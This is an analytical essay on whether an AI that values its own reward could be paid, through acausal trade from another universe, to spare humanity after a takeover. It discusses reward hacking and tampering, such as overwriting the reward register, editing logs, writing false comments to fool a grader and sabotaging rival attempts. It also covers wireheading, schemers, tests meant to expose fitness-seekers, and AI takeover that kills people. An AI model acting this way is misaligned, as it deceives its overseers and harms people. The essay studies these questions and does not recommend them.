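# Whether an AI that values its own reward can be paid from another universe

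## The proposed trade with a distant universe and the objection to it

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence worry about a takeover, in which a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) gains control of Earth and has no use for the people on it. Some of them have suggested that humanity might survive even then, because another civilisation might offer the AI something in return for sparing people. That civilisation would be in another universe, or in another branch of this one, where humans succeeded in giving their AI the goals they intended. The two sides could never meet or exchange messages. A deal made under those conditions is called acausal trade, an idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

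One objection to the scheme is that the AI might come out of training caring only about its own reward, the numerical score engineers use to train many AI systems. It is hard to see what a distant civilisation could give such an AI.

### How reward trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. Suppose engineers training a language model to write code ask it for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and its program passes eight of ten tests. In *ExecVerify* (2026), a project that trained a small coding model this way, the reward is the fraction of tests passed, so this program would get 0.8. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simpler rule, under which the reward is 1 if the whole test run succeeds and 0 if it fails or takes too long, so the same program would get 0.

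The number has no effect until a training algorithm uses it to change the model. *ExecVerify* has its model make eight attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares their scores. If the scores average 0.5, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings so that the steps behind an attempt that scored 0.8 become slightly more likely, and the steps behind one that scored 0.3 slightly less likely. After hundreds of these rounds, the model writes code that passes more tests.

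That number is the reward signal. The policy is the trained system that chooses what code to write. It is distinct from the training algorithm, which changes the policy. When people ask what a misaligned AI would want, they mean the policy.

An episode, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines it, is a set of actions that share a reward. Here it is everything the model writes in one attempt. An episode need not match a conversation, though. If the engineers also train the model to check its own work for mistakes, and score the checking separately, then the checking is an episode of its own even if it sits in the same transcript. Some training processes also hand out rewards at several points along the way. Each action then gets credit for the rewards from that point on, with later ones counting for less, and the total is the action's return:

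$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Language models usually get a single score at the end of an episode, in which case every action in it gets credit for that same score.

The remaining term, the register, is the machine memory that holds the 0.8 from when the script finishes until the training algorithm fetches it. Normally the register agrees with the tests, but nothing guarantees this. Redwood Research describes an AI that finds a bug and overwrites the number the algorithm is about to use, while the tests still fail and the log still shows a low score. So even in this small example, "high reward" could mean that the tests passed, that the log shows a good number, or that a good number reaches the algorithm.

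None of this requires the policy to know about reward or want it. A model can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs the tests do not cover, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out. Scoring well through a solution nobody intended is called reward hacking, and it can be pure habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks the difficult tests "skip" without reasoning about how it is scored. The paper reserves the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and fits its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

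Such a reward-seeker may want reward terminally, for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. For example, an instrumental reward-seeker might seek high scores during training only so that the engineers leave its other goals alone. If it ultimately wants paperclips, a distant civilisation can give it what it wants by making them. The objection is about an AI that wants reward for its own sake.

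### How the trade would work

Acausal trade happens, in the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's definition, when two agents reach a deal although they cannot interact causally, and in some cases although neither is sure that the other exists. His example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. In a prisoner's dilemma each of two players cooperates or defects without talking to the other. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, yet both end up better off if both cooperate. Against an exact copy, the reasoning that leads one player to cooperate leads the other there too, so a player who cooperates can expect the good outcome, even if the copy is in another universe and no signal passes between them. (Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, still recommends defecting.)

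Trade in the fuller sense does not require the players to be alike. According to the *acausal trade* entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, the two agents can have quite different goals, as long as each can predict what the other would do.

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches that no longer affect one another. Suppose two branches share a history up to the first powerful AIs. In the human branch, people align their AI, spread into space and come to own a great many planets. In the AI branch, a misaligned AI takes over Earth. It wants as many paperclips as possible, the field's standard example of a goal that doesn't benefit humans. The people in the AI branch have no power left and nothing to offer, but those in the human branch do have something to offer and would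 like their counterparts to live.

The humans making the offer first work out, with the help of their own AI, what sorts of AI won in the branches where things went badly and how each would respond to the prospect of payment. They turn some of their planets into paperclips only if they predict that the paperclip AI would spare its humans in return. The paperclip AI cannot see any of this, so it has to infer that a branch like the human one probably exists, that people there would have a motive to make this offer, and that they would be good at predicting what it will do. It can then conclude that there are probably more paperclips in existence if it spares its humans than if it does not.

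Matolcsi puts figures on the bargain. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, offers ten planets to an AI that leaves humanity alone on Earth, which costs the AI one planet. The price falls with the number of people it kills while taking over, but an AI that permanently leaves some human population alive and free would still earn two. (Payment in this version goes to AIs inside simulations that the successful humans run, an arrangement that Matolcsi regards as basically the same deal.) Let $p$ be the probability, by the AI's own estimate, that ten planets of paperclips will exist if it spares the humans and will not exist otherwise. Sparing them is worth it when

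$$10p > 1,$$

that is, when $p$ is above 10%. If the humans offer a thousand planets, one chance in a thousand is the break-even point. This sum treats the two branches as carrying equal weight, which they need not do, but it shows why the proposal appeals to people. The favour is cheap and the payer is rich. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the cost of keeping humans physically alive, most of it from a slightly slower industrial expansion, at probably well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually command.

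The AI might try to cheat by counting on the payment and killing the humans anyway. Courts and reputations discourage cheating in ordinary trade, but here only prediction does. If the AI would back out at the last moment, a good predictor foresees this and makes no paperclips for it, according to LessWrong. The payment therefore has to depend on the AI sparing the humans, because if the human branch made the paperclips regardless, the AI would have no reason to hold back.

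The payers give up planets they could have filled with things they enjoy so that people they will never meet can go on living. Matolcsi concedes that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, because it gives up several planets to save one. It makes sense for people who care a lot about whether a doomed Earth survives but not much about whether they own a million planets or 999,990. Matolcsi would pay out of an ordinary wish for friends and their children to live.

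So both parties have to care about things beyond their reach. LessWrong answers the worry that no agent could do this by pointing out that people care about strangers in distant countries and even wish that the long dead had suffered less. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL*, an essay on a related form of cooperation with distant agents, uses "universe-wide values" for a strong form of such caring: if a person with these values could have a large enough effect beyond the region that light from here can ever reach, that effect would dominate the person's choices. A goal is universe-wide in the sense needed here if its object counts wherever it exists. The paperclip AI has such a goal because it values a paperclip in the human branch as much as one on Earth, and the trade depends on this. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists acausal trade among the possible reasons for an AI to keep humans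 alive, but adds that the AI would have to care about some such mechanism, "which isn't obvious".

### The objection as an argument

Suppose instead that the AI on Earth is a far more capable descendant of the coding model, and that it came out of training wanting only a high number in its own register. The people in the human branch predict this correctly and want to make it an offer. They could fill ten planets with memory chips that all read 1.0, or even build an exact copy of the AI and give the copy the highest possible score, but neither would change the register on Earth.

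Set out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. Nobody can pay an agent except in what its goals count as better.
2. A reward-seeker's goals count only its own reward signal.
3. Nobody in another universe can affect that signal.
4. Misaligned AIs will be reward-seekers of this kind.

The first three claims imply that distant payment cannot get a reward-seeker to do anything in return. The fourth applies that result to the AIs that humans may actually get.

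Let $a$ be what the AI does on Earth, $d$ what the distant humans do, and $r(a,d)$ the resulting reward signal. By premise 2, the value the AI places on an outcome depends only on $r$. By premise 3, $r(a,d) = r(a,d')$ for any two things, $d$ and $d'$, that the distant humans might do. The AI therefore values sparing its humans exactly as much with the offered planets as without them, so by premise 1 the planets are not a payment. In the earlier sum, the value of the ten planets becomes zero. Offering more planets or improving the prediction would not help, because the AI could be certain that the planets are there and still have no reason to care.

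The conclusion is only that a reward-seeker would not spare people for the sake of anything that happens in another universe. It might still leave them alone because they pose no threat to its register, or because removing them is not worth the effort.

Premises 1 to 3 concern logic, broadly understood to include the meaning of words and the theory of choice, and can be assessed without training a model. Premise 1 is close to a definition of payment. Premise 2 also works more like a definition than a description of certain machines, since it picks out which AIs the argument is about. Its phrase "its own reward signal" needs care, because "high reward" could mean many things even for a median function and ten tests. If "affect" in Premise 3 means "cause a change in", physics settles the premise, since no cause crosses from one branch to another. But acausal trade isn't supposed to work through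 causes. Anyone who finds the paperclip deal sensible has already accepted that an agent can have reasons to act that don't depend on cause and effect, and will want to know whether a reason of that sort could affect a register.

Premise 4 is a prediction about training, so evidence could count for or against it. Højmark and colleagues, for instance, tested versions of one OpenAI model from several points in its training to see how far its behaviour followed its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such findings don't bear on premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 also requires more than reward-seeking as they define it. Their definition covers AIs that want reward as a means as well as those that want it as an end, and only the latter are out of the distant humans' reach. Someone could accept the first three premises, reject the fourth, and conclude that the objection is correct about a kind of AI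 that nobody will build.

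## What an AI that values reward would want

Under Premise 2, the AI cares only about "its own reward signal", which could mean the grader's verdict, the entry in the log, or the number that adjusts the model. During ordinary training, all three go up when the coding model's program passes more tests. An AI that wants any of them will therefore try to pass the tests, and nobody watching could tell which one it wants. The difference matters only when the AI can raise one without raising the others.

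### The verdict, the log and the update

Suppose the AI is near the end of an episode and has written a bad program. The grader this time is a second model that reads the code, and it is going to give 0.3. The AI has time for one more action. It could overwrite the number in the register just before the training algorithm fetches it, or edit the log. It could also add a comment to the code falsely claiming that the program handles every case, which would fool the grader into giving 0.9.

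| Last action | Grader's verdict | Number in the log | Number used to update the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the register | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Edit the log | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Write the false comment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If an AI wants the training algorithm to receive a high number, it overwrites the register. If it wants a good number on record, it edits the log, even though the training algorithm will still treat the episode as a failure. If it wants the grader's approval, it writes the false comment, because it doesn't value a perfect score that the grader never gave.

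Redwood Research counts an AI as a reward-seeker whether it wants the literal reward number or something immediately behind it, such as the score a grading model would assign. A stranger possibility is an AI that wants the log to show a high reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) tries to predict an AI's motives from which ones training would strengthen. On that approach, if the AI edits the log but not the number used in training, the edit doesn't strengthen its desire for a high logged reward. If it can't edit the log and has to pass tests instead, training does strengthen that desire. So the desire could survive training as long as the log was secure.

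Measuring reward-seeking doesn't necessarily reveal which of these an AI wants. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a list from the safety lab Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as sensitivity to what a model believes the grader prefers. An AI that wanted only the register would also show that sensitivity, because the grader's preferences normally determine what goes into the register.

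The distant humans can't reach the log or the register. Whether they could give the AI approval it values is a little less clear. A grader in the human branch who predicted this AI accurately could approve of it, but whether the AI would care depends on whose approval it learned to want.

### Single actions and rival attempts

An AI could also want a high return on just its current action, rather than a high score for the whole episode. An action's return is the discounted sum of rewards from that action onwards, and training reinforces each action according to its return. With one score $R$ at the end and no discounting, every action's return is $R$, so this AI behaves exactly like one that wants a high score for the episode. But engineers sometimes give individual actions a separate bonus. Redwood Research describes a technique, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that in effect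 adds an approval term $a_t$ to each action's return, making that return $R + a_t$.

Suppose the AI's first action is to choose a plan for writing a program. The overseer likes plan A and gives it an approval bonus of 0.5, but the program it leads to will score only 0.6. Plan B gets a bonus of 0.1 and leads to a program that scores 0.8. An AI that wants return on the action adds the bonus to the score and picks A, for a total of 1.1 against 0.9, while an AI that wants only the episode's final score picks B.

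The difference matters more if the AI gets control of the reward system. Breaking in might take a hundred actions, with the last one setting the rewards. If the AI chooses each action only for that action's own return, it can give the last action the maximum reward and the other ninety-nine nothing. Redwood Research compares this to Parfit's hitchhiker, a decision theory puzzle in which a stranded traveller promises to pay a driver for a lift but has no further reason to pay after reaching town, so a driver who foresees this won't stop. An AI that wants reward for the episode doesn't have this problem, because every action in the episode shares the same score.

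Redwood Research does not find the hitchhiker problem very reassuring. The AI taking the last action would give up almost nothing by keeping its side of the bargain with the other ninety-nine, so even slight concern for them, or a rough habit of keeping bargains that require little sacrifice, would be enough for cooperation.

Redwood Research raises the odder possibility of an AI that wants to score higher than the other attempts at the same problem. The training algorithm in *ExecVerify* compares eight attempts at each problem, so an attempt benefits from outscoring the others. In that setup, such an AI would rather score 0.6 while the other seven attempts get 0.1 than have all eight score 0.9, and it would sabotage the other attempts if it could.

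### Influence and the honest test

Some AIs might care about the continued influence over the AI's behavior that reward brings them during development. Redwood Research calls these influence-seekers. A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the one doing the work after the company deploys the AI, and it will give up reward to achieve this. Reward-seekers and influence-seekers both belong to a wider family of fitness-seekers, AIs that want the development process to select them or want something close to the cause of being selected.

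High reward usually leads to selection, so engineers need an unusual offer to tell a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker. In an honest test, they put the AI in an isolated container and truthfully offer it full control over its own training process, including the power to set its reward to the maximum. They explain the situation openly, so the AI will probably understand that they may not deploy it if it takes the reward. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode takes the reward anyway, while an influence-seeker declines.

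The weak point is that the AI has to believe the offer. It has no obvious way of knowing that the engineers won't interrupt as soon as it tries to take the reward and then train it not to try again. Engineers could build up a record of keeping their word, or train the AI to trust them, though Redwood Research doubts that either is sure to work. And if they train the AI on its bad results in honest tests, they may teach it not to believe them when they say a test is honest.

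Taking the offer is therefore much better evidence than refusing it. An AI that refuses may be an influence-seeker, a suspicious reward-seeker, or just well behaved. It may also be what *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls a schemer, an AI that wants influence in deployment to achieve some further goal.

The test is also a small trade, in which the engineers get evidence that their AI is misaligned and the AI gets its reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) includes honest tests among the deals that developers could make with such AIs, many of which would take very little to satisfy. Anyone who can reach a reward-seeker's register can therefore pay it easily, but the objection concerns people who can't reach the register.

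### Wireheading and the delusion box

An AI that gets reward by taking control of the reward signal is wireheading. The usual comparison is with laboratory rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and kept pressing it instead of eating or sleeping.

The formal treatment goes back to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011). Its idealised agents have unlimited computing power and are modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its observations. The paper places a delusion box between the agent and the world. A delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any time.

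They ask which of four agents would use the box. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, even if trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, which generously assumes perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent will certainly use the box once

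$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, being two-thirds sure of the box is enough.

An agent whose goal is to observe some particular event uses the box to fake the observation. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly uses the box to make them predictable. An agent that wants knowledge has little reason to use the box, because observations it made up would teach it very little about the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in their environment, only in "some inner value".

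The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and let all its other observations through, so it still sees what is going on and can still plan. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and consider a simple case where the only threat is that a dumb program will replace the agent and stop faking the reward. The agent's reward is 1 as long as its original code keeps running and disappears if it loses that code, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. An AI like this would care what humans did to its hardware, but an offer of planets in another branch wouldn't make the hardware any safer.

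### One diagram, three routes to reward

In the delusion box the agent corrupts what it observes. It could instead corrupt the program that turns observations into a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with causal influence diagrams. These show an agent's decision, its reward and whatever lies between them, with an arrow from one thing to another where the first can affect the second.

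Their running example is a robot on a small grid that is supposed to push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. Two settings, $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$, determine its reward at each step:

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designers want the diamond setting at $+1$ and the rock setting at $-1$, but each setting is a tile on the grid that flips between $+1$ and $-1$ when the robot steps on it. In another version, the reward program's only information about the grid comes from a camera, and the robot can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens.

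Put both possibilities into one diagram. A square on the left stands for the robot's action, and a diamond shape on the right stands for its reward. Three routes lead from one to the other:

- **The intended route.** The action moves a diamond into the goal area, the camera image shows it there, and the reward goes up.
- **Tampering with the inputs.** The action changes how the image relates to the grid, by means of a picture on the lens. The image shows diamonds that aren't there, and the reward goes up.
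- **Tampering with the reward function.** The action flips a setting. The grid and the image can be perfectly accurate, and the reward goes up because the program now pays for rocks.

With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, a robot that leaves the settings as the designers want them can earn at most 1 per step. If it sets both to $+1$ and collects everything, it earns 3 per step. Everitt and colleagues show that this is the best strategy for a standard reinforcement-learning agent in their example.

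Under the diagram's rule, an agent can want to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from its action to its reward. A missing path rules out this motive, but a path shows only that tampering might increase the reward. For example, if the program already gave the maximum reward whatever happened, the robot would have no reason to tamper with it. If we add a circle for what people do in another branch, no arrow runs from it to the reward. This is premise 3 in graphical form, at least as far as causes go.

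Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that might sound like a reward-seeker and isn't one. Write $S_t$ for the state of the grid at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ for the settings at that step. At step $k$, the standard agent wants to maximise the left-hand sum below, and the alternative agent wants to maximise the right-hand one:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

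The formulas for the two agents differ only in a subscript. The standard agent scores each future state by the reward settings that will be in force then, so it gains by changing them. The alternative agent scores every future state by the settings in force now. If those settings reward diamonds, it gains nothing by changing them to reward rocks, and it may even protect them from change.

This agent could still be fooled by its own camera. Bill Hibbard proposes calculating how good an outcome is from the agent's model of the world rather than from its raw observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents this as the natural way to avoid wireheading. The agent knows that the diamond on its lens is only a picture, so its model contains no extra diamond. The approach needs an accurate model, but Hibbard answers that an agent with a bad model has simpler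 problems than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

With these repairs, an agent judges outcomes by its model of the world, using its present standards, so it cares about diamonds. If its standards count diamonds anywhere and its model includes other branches, people in those branches can offer it diamonds in a distant trade. Someone who says that an AI "values reward" may mean that it values whatever its reward function measures, and premise 2 does not cover such an AI.

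### Wireheading and reward hacking

Reward hacking is broader than reward tampering. If the coding model notices that all ten tests use lists of five numbers and writes a program that works only for lists of that length, it has hacked its reward. But it has not interfered with the tests, which ran properly, or with the register, which holds what they produced. Everitt and colleagues do not count such gaming as tampering, which requires the agent to improperly influence the reward process itself.

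Gaming a grader and taking it over can overlap. Everitt and colleagues treat fooling the reward function with doctored inputs as one variety of gaming. The distinction is even less clear when models grade their own work because, as *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out, a model that evaluates itself may gain some control over its own reward. Such a model could start using phrasings that raise its grades without improving its work, and it would be hard to say whether it had gamed the grader or taken it over.

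Neither behaviour is enough to show what the AI wants. The rat-like behaviour suggests that the AI cares about the signal for its own sake, but an AI that wanted paperclips might also seize its reward register if a high score would stop the engineers from changing its goals.

### Reward as an end and as a means

The paperclip AI seeks reward instrumentally, to protect its long-term goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests telling it from a terminal reward-seeker by convincing the AI that graders can no longer affect that goal. An instrumental reward-seeker should then stop trying to please them, whereas a terminal one should carry on. Apollo's list says that today's reward-seeking is probably terminal, but acknowledges that the lab's own results fit either reading.

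A takeover would change those beliefs without any help from researchers. Once the paperclip AI controls Earth, no engineer can retrain it, so a high score is no longer useful to it. It still wants paperclips, and the distant humans can offer it those. An AI could therefore pursue only its score throughout training and still be open to the trade, so the objection works only if the AI values reward for its own sake.

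Even if an AI wants reward only as a means, distant payment will work only if the other branch can serve the AI's final goal. An influence-seeker wants reward to keep its influence over what this AI does here on Earth, and a distant civilisation can't affect that any more than it can affect the register. The objection therefore also applies to some AIs that don't ultimately care about reward.

Real AIs may well have mixed motives. Redwood Research expects fitness-seeking goals to come with other motivations attached, and considers an AI that mostly wants reward but gives a little weight to some long-term ambition. Suppose the value of an outcome to such an AI is

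$$V = r + \varepsilon n,$$

where $r$ is the number in its register, $n$ is the number of planets of paperclips in existence, and $\varepsilon$ is tiny. After the takeover it can hold $r$ at the maximum whatever it does about paperclips. On Matolcsi's terms, sparing the humans costs it one planet and brings in ten with probability $p$. It may also put the register at some slight risk, which lowers the expected value of $r$ by $\delta$. The AI gains from the deal when

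$$\varepsilon(10p - 1) > \delta.$$

If the humans are no threat to the register, $\delta$ is zero and the condition is again $10p > 1$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. An AI that is almost entirely a reward-seeker could then be as open to distant payment as a pure paperclip maximiser. If the humans are even a small threat, the reward term can easily outweigh the other term. Premise 2 needs the word "only", and an AI with a trace of some other goal may not satisfy it.

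### When nothing computes a reward

Often nobody is computing a reward. A company may deploy a trained model without scoring what it does. An AI that has taken over Earth may be in the same position, with its engineers gone and the training programs switched off. There would be no current episode in the usual sense, and the register that holds the reward might be empty or might not exist.

Redwood Research thinks it is unclear what a reward-seeker would want once training is over. It might keep acting as though it were still in training. Redwood Research calls an AI that always does this a conditioning fitness-seeker. However strong the evidence that training is over, this AI works out the most likely way it could still be in training and does whatever would earn reward in that case. A non-conditioning fitness-seeker gives reward less weight as it becomes more confident that nobody is training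 it, and its other motives take over. It might want to make paperclips, for example, or it might have some ordinary decency towards people that would make paying it unnecessary.

One reason to expect conditioning is that an AI that relaxes whenever it believes training is over will sometimes do so by mistake during training and lose reward. But this pressure could be weak. If nothing in training looks as much like deployment as deployment itself does, the AI never gets a low score for relaxing when it is as sure that training is over as it would be in deployment.

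The AI might also reconsider what it wants. Redwood Research imagines an AI that sees how much its own work has changed its surroundings and knows that its developers don't train models after release. The concept of reward gives little guidance to an AI that already controls the whole reward process, or that is deciding what to do with the stars, so a great deal depends on what it decides to aim for instead. Redwood Research thinks the outcome would be hard to predict, but suspects that long-term goals have an advantage, because wanting reward now gives an AI no reason to make sure it still wants reward later. If the AI ends up wanting paperclips, premise 2 will have been true of it throughout training but false by the time the distant humans' offer could matter.

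## Whether a goal about oneself can be served from another universe

Suppose that after training and a takeover, the AI still wants a high number in its own register. The distant humans can put high numbers in as many other registers as they like, so the objection holds only if the AI cares which register contains the number.

### Goals with "I" in them

Philosophers studied this feature in beliefs before they studied it in wants. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper whose torn sack was making the mess, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with "John Perry" doesn't explain why he stopped, unless he also believed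 "I am John Perry", which still contains "I".

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both think their world is very good and want nothing in it to be different, and neither much cares which god he is. If one of them did want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want to have an additional property, that of living on the tallest mountain, but he would still want nothing about the world to change.

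This kind of goal is about the agent that has it, so it is self-regarding, or what philosophers call *de se*. The AI on Earth wants to be an AI whose register reads high. If the distant humans fill ten registers, ten more machines have that property, but the AI on Earth is still not one of them. Lewis contrasts a crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who wants to live in a better part of town. The paperclip AI is like the crusader because it welcomes an improvement anywhere. The register AI is like the snob, who gains nothing when another city gets a nicer neighbourhood.

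An exact copy of the AI would be no better able to receive the payment on its behalf. If a program's goal is to raise the number at a certain address in its own memory, and someone copies the program to a second machine, the copy will act on the second machine's memory instead. A commenter under Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) makes the same point about a file offset, a number that marks a position on a disk and picks out different data on a computer with different files. The two copies have the same goal in the sense that each tries to raise the number in its own memory, but raising one number does nothing for the other copy's goal.

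A goal could also specify its register by description, for instance "the register of an AI with such-and-such weights" (weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). If an AI in another universe has the same weights, its register also fits the description, and the distant humans can fill it. The description excludes that register if it includes a place or a serial number that only the Earth register has.

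Philosophers still argue about whether "I" thoughts need special treatment, and some hold that they only raise a more general problem about how thoughts refer to things. Perry (2022) clarified his earlier position in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* The objection doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because a goal about a particular register is equally out of the distant humans' reach whether it identifies the register by serial number or by the word "my".

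### What a distant party would have to improve

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, which introduced the idea Finnveden builds on, Oesterheld (2017) observes that some agents care almost exclusively about their own part of the multiverse, perhaps out of egoism or because other universes strike them as absurd. Agents in other universes will find it very difficult or impossible to benefit such agents, and so can't cooperate with them.

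Oesterheld's extreme case is the Namuhs, an imaginary species living under different laws of physics in a universe nobody else can reach. They have an advanced decision theory and think about problems like this one more readily than humans do. But they care only about Namuhs, and they don't count simulated ones. Nobody outside their universe can do anything for them, so their skill at decision theory is irrelevant. If they instead valued conscious beings in general but suspected that few other species were conscious, conscious outsiders could do them some good just by living well. The register AI resembles the Namuhs, except that it cares only about itself rather than a whole species.

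A self-regarding goal doesn't have to be selfish, though. Someone who is determined never to lie has a goal about their own conduct, and a distant civilisation of truthful strangers does nothing to fulfil it. Oesterheld points out that many people also dislike it when anyone lies, and the strangers' honesty does satisfy that preference.

Selfishness doesn't rule out this kind of cooperation either. Oesterheld adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people each send in a letter without consulting the others. A "C" gives every other player \$2, and a "D" gives the sender \$5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. If they all think alike, they will all send the same letter, so a player can expect 19 × \$2 = \$38 if she sends C and \$5 if she sends D. The selfish players cooperate because the others' letters add money to their own accounts. An agent who cooperates from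 another universe, however, adds nothing to a reward register on Earth.

This also settles the worry about premise 3, that an agent might have a reason to act that doesn't run through cause and effect. Let $U(a,d)$ be the value the AI places on the outcome when it does $a$ and the distant humans do $d$, and let $P(d \mid a)$ be the probability it gives to $d$ on the supposition that it does $a$. An AI that treats its own choice as evidence about theirs rates each action at

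$$V(a) = \sum_d P(d \mid a)\, U(a,d).$$

For the paperclip AI, sparing the humans raises the probability of a $d$ in which more paperclips exist, so $V$ goes up. For the register AI, $U(a,d)$ is the same number $u(a)$ whatever $d$ is, so

$$V(a) = u(a) \sum_d P(d \mid a) = u(a),$$

because the probabilities add up to one. The AI could be certain that its choice matches theirs and the payment would still drop out of the sum. Acausal reasoning can connect the AI's choice to the humans' choice, but their choice must still make a difference to something the AI values, and that part of the deal depends on ordinary causes in the place where they act. (The sum does assume that the AI knows which universe its register is in. An AI that thinks the payers might be simulating it, or one that follows a policy it would have chosen before learning where it was, needs separate treatment.)

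Premise 1, that nobody can pay an agent except in what its goals count as better, is convincing here, and distance further limits what can serve as payment. People on Earth could pay the register AI with things it wants only as a means, such as spare parts or a guard for its data centre. Most ordinary payment works like this, since few people want money for its own sake. A guard in another universe can't protect the AI's data centre in this one, so the distant humans can offer only what the AI values as an end.

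### Four goals and one offer

To compare goals, count paperclips in planets' worth. Let $c_{\text{here}}$ be the amount in the AI's own universe and $c_{\text{there}}$ the amount in the payers' universe. Let $r$ be 1 if the AI's register holds the maximum reward and 0 if it doesn't. Let $n$ be the number of other registers, in either universe, that belong to AIs of the same design and hold the maximum. Four AIs might then have these goals:

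$$U_1 = c_{\text{here}} + c_{\text{there}}, \qquad U_2 = c_{\text{here}}, \qquad U_3 = r, \qquad U_4 = r + n.$$

Four AIs can have four different goals. The first wants paperclips in any universe, the second wants paperclips in this one, the third wants its own register to be full, and the fourth wants the registers of all AIs of its design to be full.

Each paperclip AI gives up one planet if it spares Earth. For the other two AIs, sparing Earth lowers the chance of keeping the register safe by one in a million, since living humans might one day reach it. The distant humans offer ten planets of paperclips to each of the first two and ten full registers to each of the others. As before, $p$ is the AI's probability that sparing the humans secures what was offered.

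| What the AI wants | Cost of sparing Earth | Value of the offer if certain | Accepts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips anywhere | 1 | 10 | $p$ is above 10% |
| Paperclips in this universe | 1 | 0 | never |
| This register full | 0.000001 | 0 | never |
| All registers of this design full | 0.000001 | 10 | $p$ is above one in ten million |

The third AI would lose far less from the deal than the first, but it still refuses. Its gain from the deal is $p \times 0 - 0.000001$, which is negative for every $p$. The gain would still be negative if the risk were one in a trillion. The AI would be indifferent between sparing the humans and killing them only if they posed no risk at all.

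The second AI also refuses, although it has no interest in reward. Its goal is impersonal, but it wants paperclips only in its own universe, which excludes the payers. That boundary may be vaguer than it looks. If the payers live in another branch of the same quantum universe, the AI has to decide whether that branch is part of "this universe". If it is, the second AI's goal is the same as the first AI's as far as these payers are concerned, and it accepts on the same terms.

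The fourth AI is by far the easiest to pay. It cares only about reward registers, yet a one-in-ten-million chance of payment is enough for it to break even. The chance must be higher if the AI has many other instances (separate running copies) on Earth. With a million of them, each facing the same one-in-a-million risk from the surviving humans, the expected loss is one full register, and $p$ must exceed 10%, as it must for the first AI.

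The objection has to use "own" in the same sense throughout. In the narrow sense, premise 3 is true and the third AI can't be paid from another universe. If "its own reward signal" covers the rewards of every AI of the same design, premise 3 is false, because the payers can build such AIs and reward them.

Dropping the "my" from a goal doesn't guarantee that a distant party can serve it. The fourth AI adds up full registers. An AI that instead wanted a high average across all AIs of its design would gain nothing from ten more full registers once every existing one was full, since the average would already be 1. The literature on acausal trade gives another example, the goal of having as many nodes as possible in a network where each node knows the name of every other. A second network in another universe can't link up with the first, so building one doesn't help. Oesterheld imagines civilisations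 of mathematicians who want interesting results to be known but see no value in a second discovery of the same proof. They are also better at mathematics than anyone who might want to help them, and have probably found most of what an outsider could offer.

The same arithmetic applies to threats. If an AI minds empty registers wherever they are, someone in another universe could threaten to build many of them. This threat wouldn't work on the third AI, for the same reason that nobody in another universe can pay it.

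### How wide "my" might be

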